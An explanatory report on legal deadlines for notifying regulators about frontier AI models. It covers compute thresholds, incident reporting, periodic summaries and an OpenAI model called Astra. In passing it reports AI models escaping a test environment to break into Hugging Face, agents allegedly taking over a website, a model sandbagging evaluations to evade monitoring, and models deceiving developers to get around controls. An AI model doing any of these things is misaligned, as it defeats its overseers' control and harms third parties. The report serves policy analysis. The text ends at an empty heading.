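# Statutory deadlines for notifying regulators that an AI model has crossed a risk threshold

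## What these deadlines are and whom they bind

Several laws now require companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to notify a public authority of certain facts about those models within a fixed time. A company may have to report the training of a model with more than a set amount of computation, a serious incident that a model caused, or the results of its assessment of the catastrophic risks of using a model in-house. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already impose such duties. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) will add more on 1 January 2027. A 2023 US executive order came before all four laws, and President Trump later revoked it.

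### Why governments want notice

A developer runs the first tests on a new model and holds the records of what the model did. It may be weeks or months before anyone outside the company has access to the model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: rules written too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave the public open to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by requiring companies to supply the evidence.

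The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) opens with findings that give the legislators' reasons for the law. The major developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but the quality of reporting varied among companies, and the state needed prompt notice of incidents so it could respond if dangerous capabilities appeared. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that regulation should begin with compulsory disclosure, because detailed rules would go out of date faster than legislators could rewrite them.

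Events in 2026 gave the argument some force. In July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, confirmed that two of its models had gone outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had steered the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on another incident, in which thousands of its AI agents allegedly took over a German website in May (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). The same month, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* described a third incident, which European officials knew about and were in touch with OpenAI over, but for which they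 had no formal report from the company. Euractiv added that the Act leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Regulators have other ways of finding out. California takes incident reports from the public, and the EU has opened channels for complaints, for businesses that build on other companies' models, and for whistleblowers. But outsiders can rarely see what a model does on its developer's own computers, and employees who can see it take a personal risk by speaking. Regulators therefore depend heavily on developers' notices. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, but it can hardly use those powers on a model it doesn't know about.

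### The five parts of a notification duty

Any duty to notify has five parts: who must notify, what triggers the duty, when the clock starts, how long it runs, and who receives the notice. California's incident rule requires a "frontier developer" to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event.

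When a deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. Suppose a developer's engineers notice strange behaviour in a model on 1 March and conclude on 31 March that it was a reportable incident. A law that allows 72 hours from the conclusion would require notice by 3 April, while one that allows 15 days from when the behaviour was first noticed would require it by 16 March.

Some duties follow a schedule and apply even if no event has occurred. Large developers in the three states must send summaries of their assessments of in-house risks, by default every three months.

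### The laws and their status in December 2026

The EU enacted the AI Act in June 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers send notices to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations of the two companies could open as early as December.

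In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a heavier predecessor to SB 53 by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, and commissioned an expert report on what to do instead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces SB 53, the lighter law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, back to that report, which appeared in June 2025 and favoured transparency. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Cal OES receives both incident reports and the periodic summaries through an online portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. More requirements may follow, as in September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to make recommendations by 16 November on wider incident reporting, among other things. Moses's (2026) *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* reports that, as of mid-November, SB 53 was still the only California law with binding duties of this kind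 on frontier developers.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The final version of 27 March 2026 adopted California's main definitions but kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules.

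Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 after a unanimous vote in the state's House. Incident reports will go to both the state's Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Only part of the law starts in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor do not start until 1 January 2028.

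At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on very large training runs. After it was revoked, a December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a June 2026 order on frontier models created only a voluntary scheme. The state deadlines are therefore under some federal threat, though Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), doubts that executive action could displace them without a clear mandate from Congress.

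### Training compute and the two thresholds

All these laws use training compute to identify the models they cover. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters, and each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers that may have a fractional part. (The state laws also count operations on whole numbers.) CSIS makes the common mistake of expanding the abbreviation as operations "per second", which would measure a chip's speed, whereas the legal thresholds count the operations in a model's entire training.

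The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and that of the three states is 10^26, ten times as much. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^25 in about eleven and a half days and 10^26 in about 116 days. A model trained there for a month would be well above the EU threshold but well below the states' threshold.

In the states, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) and other material modifications. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold during the second phase.

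Compute is an attractive test because a developer can calculate it in advance and an official can check it against records, but it is only a proxy for what a model can do. California's legislators acknowledged this when they wrote that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Both thresholds may change. The EU's is "currently under review", according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, but the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it. Even an unchanged threshold will cover more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring reported in July 2026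 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### Which developers the laws cover

In the state laws, a "frontier model" is a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained and adaptable one, whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained such a model or has started to. The California and New York definitions include computing power that the developer "intends to use", so a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, months before the model passes the threshold. These definitions probably don't cover a small firm that makes minor changes to someone else's very large model, because they count the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

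A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a rich group counts as large. A start-up with one enormous model and $40 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents, but it need not send the state its assessments of in-house risks. In New York and Illinois, large developers must also file a disclosure statement identifying themselves, which gives the authorities a list of companies to expect reports from.

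The three laws apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters. Crowell & Moring interprets them as covering any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which in practice means nearly every major frontier developer worldwide.

The AI Act uses a different category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. This is a model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so a startup with little income has the same duty to notify as a large company.

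### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The state laws define "catastrophic risk" in the same words, and the term matters because both incident reports and in-house risk summaries depend on it. It means a foreseeable, material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, with a frontier model making a material contribution. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

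- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

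Because the term refers to a risk, it can apply before anyone is harmed, but its threshold is very high. An unsupervised model that could do $300 million of damage in a cyberattack would fall short of it. A model likely to carry out twenty separate $100 million attacks might also fall short, since none of the three statutes specifies when a series of events counts as a "single incident". According to CSIS, the European rules also cover disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights, environmental harm and large-scale manipulation, which the American definitions mostly do not.

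### The stages of a model's life

A model goes through roughly five stages. In planning, the developer decides how much compute to use. Training begins with a long original run, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In evaluation, staff and sometimes outside experts test what the model can do, including whether it could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The developer's employees then use the model internally, for instance to write software or research the next model. Finally, the developer releases it to customers. These stages overlap considerably. Testing often begins before training ends, and internal use continues after release.

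The state laws mainly distinguish between models that have been released and those that have not, using the word "deploy". To deploy a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. SB 53 and New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) exclude sharing a model with a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also excludes sharing mainly for research. A developer can therefore give a model to outside testers, and let all its employees use it, without deploying it. None of the statutes defines "third party", so it is unclear whether the term covers a sister company in the same group.

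A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a model. The report describes the model and, for large developers, summarises the assessments of its catastrophic risks. Before deployment, the developer does not have to publish any report on the model, however capable the model is. Duties to the authorities begin earlier. "Catastrophic risk" covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and the incident forms in California and Illinois must record whether the incident was associated with internal use.

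## Which event triggers a notification

One model can trigger several of these duties at different times. Its developer may have to notify the European Commission before training has finished and report an incident to a state during testing, while periodic summaries are due even if no such event occurs. Which duty applies depends on whether the model has passed a compute threshold, been involved in an incident or shown a dangerous capability in a test, or whether a filing date has arrived.

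The expert report that shaped SB 53 notes that thresholds differ in how early a company can tell it has reached them, how easily it can measure them and how well outsiders can verify the result. The California Legislature quoted the report in its July 2025 analysis of the bill. The same criteria are useful for comparing triggers, and so is considering how a developer could avoid each one.

The table lists the duties to notify an authority. It omits documents that a developer only has to publish.

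| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities (the Act presumes this above 10^25 FLOP) | Without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will | European Commission |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay; under the Code of Practice, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, longer for other harms | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
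| EU Code of Practice | Release of a systemic-risk model | Model report before the model goes on the market | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES |
| California SB 53 | Calendar: internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Cal OES |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that one occurred | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
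| New York RAISE Act | Calendar: internal-use summary | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | The same office |
| New York RAISE Act | Calendar: disclosure statement | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renewal every two years or on a material change | The same office |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
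| Illinois SB 315 | Calendar: internal-use summary | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | State emergency management agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Calendar: disclosure statement | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renewal every year or on a material change | State emergency management agency |
| All three state laws | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
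| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developing, or intending to develop, a model above 10^26 operations; acquiring a very large computing cluster | Ongoing reports | Federal government, through the Department of Commerce |

### Compute thresholds

Only the EU and the revoked US order treat computation alone as a reason to notify. In the three states, passing the 10^26 threshold does not by itself require notifying anyone.

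A compute threshold can trigger a notification before training starts. The two-week deadline in the European Commission's *Article 52* can run from the day a provider learns that its model *will* meet the condition. The reason, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that training takes a lot of planning and companies allocate computing resources in advance. Outsiders can also roughly check a model's compute, because chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills leave records.

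Compute is only a proxy for danger, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it focused on the largest models and could miss dangerous smaller ones. A threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the systemic-risk part of the Code of Practice, assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. If that happens, the AI Office will no longer be able to use notices to decide which models to examine first.

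A developer could try to stay below a compute threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by using less computation in training and more when the model answers questions. Splitting the training into stages would not help in the states, which count the compute from every stage. Avoidance is harder in the EU, at least legally, because the compute figure in the European Commission's *Article 51* only creates a presumption. A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities must notify even if the model was trained with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, though the Commission would have trouble detecting a failure to do so.

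California's experts concluded that compute works best as a cheap first filter, to pick out companies that may deserve closer scrutiny.

### Incidents

An incident gives the regulator something concrete to investigate, but only after something has gone wrong. Three of the four types of critical safety incident in the state laws involve actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model's ability to disable a power grid is not itself an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the EU duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life, including the time before release. The short deadlines in the table, which BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes, also apply only after harm or a breach has happened.

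Outsiders' ability to check an incident depends on where it took place. If a model has broken into another company's systems, that company may find traces of the attack, but misbehaviour on the developer's own computers usually stays hidden. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique of the California law, argued that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

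A developer can avoid this trigger by not monitoring its training runs, since it is then unlikely to discover incidents in them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered all the training runs and other uses in which its models had access to tools. Such gaps can have ordinary reasons, such as the computing power that monitoring requires, which OpenAI estimated for its new monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. But the regulator isn't notified of an undiscovered incident, whether the developer limited its monitoring to evade the duty or to save money.

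*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while they train and evaluate new models. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told the reporter that the expense could protect established firms from newer competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. A monitoring duty would make the incident trigger more reliable, but the trigger would still depend on an incident happening.

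### Dates in the calendar

A duty to file by fixed calendar dates is the easiest kind for officials to check, because they only need to see whether the document arrived on time. Judging whether the document is complete is much harder.

The due date of a periodic report does not depend on when the developer finds a danger. If a large frontier developer sends its internal-use summary on 1 April and finds a serious danger on 2 April, the default schedule allows it to wait until 1 July to report it. If findings were spread evenly over the three months, the average wait would be about six and a half weeks. The wait can be longer under a different schedule. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, whereas New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the state office to agree to the change. Illinois has a similar rule to New York's.

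Developers also have some control over what the summaries contain. The summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer could keep an assessment out of one summary by scheduling it for the week after the filing date. Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks, which limits how long they can put off testing, but they write those frameworks themselves.

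Disclosure statements are even less connected to the risk. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a company to list its names, offices, owners and contacts. The state office may require more, but nothing on the statutory list concerns what a model can do. A company would therefore have to update its statement if it moved its headquarters, but not if its model gained the ability to break into banks.

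### Findings of dangerous capability

Many developers define capability levels in advance and test their models against them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity. A finding that a model has reached such a level is the notification trigger closest to the risk the laws address, and it can come before the model is released and before anyone is hurt.

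It is also the hardest for outsiders to verify, because the developer designs, runs and interprets the tests it depends on. The California Legislature's July 2025 analysis argued that disclosing the thresholds would help, since outside experts could then test models against them. They would still need access to the model, which only the developer can give before release.

Tests can also miss capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. The researchers had set up that behaviour, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. Still, a notification duty based on test scores depends on those scores reflecting what the model can do.

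A developer could avoid a capability trigger by setting its thresholds high, testing late, or describing a worrying result as inconclusive. A legal deadline might encourage this, because the companies that tested most carefully would have the most to report. The Code of Practice deals with late testing by having signatories run lighter evaluations at set points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. A law could add a deadline for reporting the results. This combination seems the most promising, because the developer would have to test at the set points rather than whenever it chose.

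### Whether any law sets a deadline for crossing a developer's own threshold

None of the laws in the table sets a deadline for notifying a regulator that a model has crossed a risk threshold. The three state laws come close, because they require large developers to publish a framework (from 2028 in Illinois) that defines the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company defines and assesses these thresholds. But none of the three laws lists crossing a threshold as a critical safety incident or gives a number of days for reporting it in any other provision.

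The EU's two-week notification deadline starts when a model has high-impact capabilities. The EU sets that threshold itself, and a model passes it only once, so Article 52 does not require a second notice if a model the Commission already knows about later proves able to attack well-defended computer systems.

Signatories to the Code of Practice also define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. They put these estimates in a safety framework, which they must complete within four weeks of notifying the Commission under Article 52 and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office may therefore know roughly when a company expects to cross its next threshold. But the estimate, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, is not a notification that a model has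 crossed the threshold.

An authority may still learn of a crossing from the next internal-use summary or, if the model is released, from the documents that accompany the release.

New York may be able to close the gap without a new statute. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the state office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Its examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. They don't include a duty to report threshold crossings, but the list is open-ended.

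### The clause that California dropped

California nearly enacted such a deadline. The July 2025 analysis noted that companies were already writing about their thresholds. Google had said Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an "early warning" level for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee's staff thought a bill focused on testing procedures and safeguards might not reveal enough about what models could do.

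Senator Wiener agreed to amendments that would have required developers to publish their thresholds, explain how they assessed them and say what they would do on reaching each one. The report accompanying a release would have had to state whether the model had reached any of them. The amendments also added reaching one of the developer's own thresholds "for the first time" as a fifth kind of critical safety incident. As with the other kinds, developers would have had to report it to the Attorney General within 15 days of discovery.

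The committee approved the amended bill on 16 July with no votes against. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists new versions on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The fifth category had been removed by the 5 September version. The California Legislature's analysis for a hearing on 11 September says that the bill had been narrowed to address opponents' concerns, and it lists many of the changes, including limiting some incident categories to events that cause harm. It does not mention the threshold clause, so it gives no specific reason for removing it. The final law kept the duty to publish thresholds, but it requires summaries of risk assessments and their results instead of an explicit statement on whether a model had attained a threshold.

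The dropped clause was unclear about whether a company would have to report a second model that reached the same level. It would also have placed the heaviest burden on companies with several early-warning levels, because crossing each one could have counted as an incident, while a company with one very high threshold might never have had to report. But it was the only one of these proposals that tied a fixed deadline to the developer's own discovery of a danger.

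### OpenAI's Astra model, August 2026

Events a year later show what the missing clause might have done. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its framework, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

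- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all levels of severity, in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal.

Some press accounts, including Quiroz-Gutierrez's, reported that Astra had "hit" the threshold in August, but on 18 August OpenAI was still saying only that the model "may" meet it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it did. By then Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen that material in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released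 the model on 3 September, two days after publishing the finding.

Neither the August statement nor the September finding started a fixed deadline for telling an authority:

- **The EU's two-week notice.** OpenAI's posts do not give Astra's training compute, but it was almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks would have run from when OpenAI knew that the model would pass that figure, probably well before August.
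- **Incident reports.** A test result is not an incident under SB 53, and OpenAI said that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and would have made no difference if they had been.
- **California's internal-use summary.** This is the duty that the August statement most plausibly engaged. OpenAI was using Astra internally, and it paused the internal work that did not meet its new security requirements. If its assessment covered catastrophic risk from that use, a summary was due at the next filing date. On the default schedule, that could have been as late as early November, two months after the release.
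- **Release documents.** California required a public transparency report by 3 September, with a summary of the risk assessments and their results. For signatories of the Code of Practice, the AI Office's model report was due before Astra went on the EU market.

Governments learned of the possible danger on 7 August because OpenAI chose to publish it. The company also said it would work with government agencies to test the model. Another developer could have said nothing for the four weeks until release without missing any deadline tied to the finding.

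Under the clause California dropped, OpenAI's deadline would have depended on what counts as "attaining" a threshold. If being unable to rule out Critical capability was enough, OpenAI would have had to report by 21 August. If only the firm conclusion counted, the 15-day period would have run from about 1 September to 16 September, and the Attorney General could have received the report 13 days after the model's public release.

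## Notifying the European Commission within two weeks

Article 52 of the AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after a model has high-impact capabilities or "it becomes known" that it will have them. The Act does not explain how to add up a model's training compute, or when a provider counts as knowing the result. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address both. They don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

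### The legal condition

The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic-risk model by its own decision under Article 51. Only high-impact capabilities create a duty to notify, since the Commission doesn't need to be told about a model it has just classified itself.

The Commission expects the standard for "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve, so a model that would qualify if trained in 2025 might not qualify if trained in 2027. Under Article 51, technical tools such as benchmarks should determine whether a model qualifies, but the Commission had not specified any when it issued the guidelines. Classification therefore depends almost entirely on the compute presumption.

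The guidelines are narrower than the Act, which requires companies to notify the European Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. Under the guidelines, the duty arises when a model meets a requirement that leads to the *presumption* that it has such capabilities. Until the Commission adopts further rules, it recognises only two such requirements. One is passing 10^25 FLOP, and the other concerns companies that substantially modify someone else's systemic-risk model. A company with an unusually efficient model just under the threshold could therefore argue that the guidelines did not require it to notify.

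A modification is large enough to require its own notice if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, another company would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it before reaching that point. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as the threshold. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would be this large, but it expected the number to grow.

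### What counts towards the total

The compute total includes pre-training (the long initial training run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble. The guidelines add a general rule that providers should count all compute that has contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. If a company has a model write 100 solutions to a problem and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, the practice answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning should count, though the guidelines don't mention them. A company that builds a model by merging older ones, or starting from an older model's parameters, must add the compute that went into those models.

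Providers can leave out compute used only to test a model, such as for evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). They can also leave out compute used for research that taught their staff to train more efficiently, for failed experiments with synthetic data, and for training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers in reinforcement learning.

Some of the exclusions make the threshold easier to avoid. The compute for synthetic data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible, so on a literal reading a company could reduce its total by publishing the data it had generated. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent", is probably the bigger gap, because the parent's training doesn't count. A company could train a parent with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house, and spend another 5 × 10^24 on a smaller model that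 it sells. The smaller model would be well under the threshold, although much of its ability would come from the parent. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it is unclear how far the Act covers models that have not left testing, so the company may not have to notify the Commission about the parent either.

### Estimating the total before a run

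The guidelines let providers choose their own method and describe two common ones. The first uses hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model that used 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP on the same chips at the same utilisation would take about 5.6 million chip-hours.

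The other method uses the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The factor of 6 reflects the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process a token, plus about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their providers need to adapt the count.

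An estimate is good enough if the provider honestly believes it to be accurate to within 30%. That is a wide margin for a model near the threshold. If a provider estimates 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.08 × 10^25 and the estimate would still be within the margin. The provider must record its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

### When the two weeks begin

The European Commission says providers should estimate a model's total compute before they start the main training run, because by then they have planned the run and set aside the chips. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must track the model's actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission once it is clear that the total has passed or will pass the threshold.

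The Commission's test is whether the provider "can reasonably foresee" that its model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. A company would gain little by avoiding the calculation, since it could have foreseen the result.

Suppose a developer plans a 150-day run on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation. Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and all of them together do 8 × 10^18. The time to reach each threshold is:

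- 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days
- 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The whole run would use about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer finishes this estimate on 4 January 2027 and starts training on 1 February. If the two-week period starts when the developer finishes the estimate, the notice is due by 18 January, two weeks before training begins. If it starts when training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, on 15 February, the notice is due by 1 March.

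The Commission would treat a notice on 1 March as six weeks late. The developer could reply that Article 52 also mentions when the requirement "is met", and that it notified the Commission within two weeks of that. This argument seems weak, because if a provider could always wait for the later event, the words about knowing in advance would have no effect. Even 18 January may be too late, because two weeks is only the outer limit and a company with a finished estimate may have no good reason to wait.

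The developer has some control over the deadline because it decides when to make the estimate. If it waited until the day training began, it would have until 15 February, the day the model passes 10^25. With a larger cluster, the notice could arrive well after the model crosses the threshold. A hundred thousand of the same chips would reach 10^25 in under three days, leaving the developer another eleven days to notify.

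The start date is harder to determine when a developer crosses the threshold by adding training in stages. If the developer planned only a 12-day run on the original 20,000 chips, it would estimate 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP and would not have to notify the Commission. A later decision to use another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, about three more days of work, would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25. The two weeks would most naturally run from that decision.

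A provider normally notifies only once for each model, and the Commission defines a model broadly. Everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, before or after release, counts as the same model. If a company sold several increasingly capable versions of that model under different names over a year, its first notice would cover all of them.

A provider that was already training a systemic-risk model when the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, or was planning to train one for later release, had until 16 August 2025 to notify the Commission. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this grace period to a model's whole life, so it may also cover newer versions a provider has built from the same pre-training run.

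### What the notice contains

The notice must show that the model has met or will meet the condition. For a model above the compute threshold, the Commission asks for the estimated total compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. Providers send the notice to a dedicated AI Office email address.

A provider that accepts the classification doesn't have to say in its notice what the model can do. This is true even after months of training, not just at the planning stage, when there is nothing to test. The notice is mainly useful for telling the AI Office that a large model is coming and whom to ask about it. The Commission's *General FAQ* from late 2024 said that the AI Office expected to start talking to providers early in development. The Commission's guidelines encouraged informal cooperation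 during training but set no dates for it.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most direct way to do so is to show that the model does not, or will not, match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should include the model's benchmark results. If it has not trained the model yet, it should include forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which predict a larger model's performance from that of smaller ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. A provider that contests its classification may therefore give the Commission far more information than one that accepts it.

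The Commission considers both how far the model exceeds the threshold and its expected abilities. This could help smaller providers as training runs grow. A company with a 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP model can reasonably argue that the model is no longer near the frontier when competitors are training with ten times as much compute. But the Commission would have to decide each case separately, which could be a lot of work if hundreds of models pass 10^25 FLOP.

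If a model could help someone build a weapon, the Commission considers that it poses a systemic risk even if its provider has trained it to refuse. The Commission treats such safeguards as part of how the provider manages the risk, so the provider cannot cite them to argue that the risk doesn't exist. This makes sense because safeguards can fail, and someone who stole the model could remove them.

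Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so a provider may have to comply for months while it waits. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it notifies the provider of its decision.

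An exempted provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially, or if it learns that they will. For instance, a provider would have to report that its model had turned out to be much more capable than forecast. This is one of the few notification duties in the EU's rules that depend on a model's growing abilities, but the guidelines don't specify how many days the provider has to meet it.

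### Designating a model without a notice

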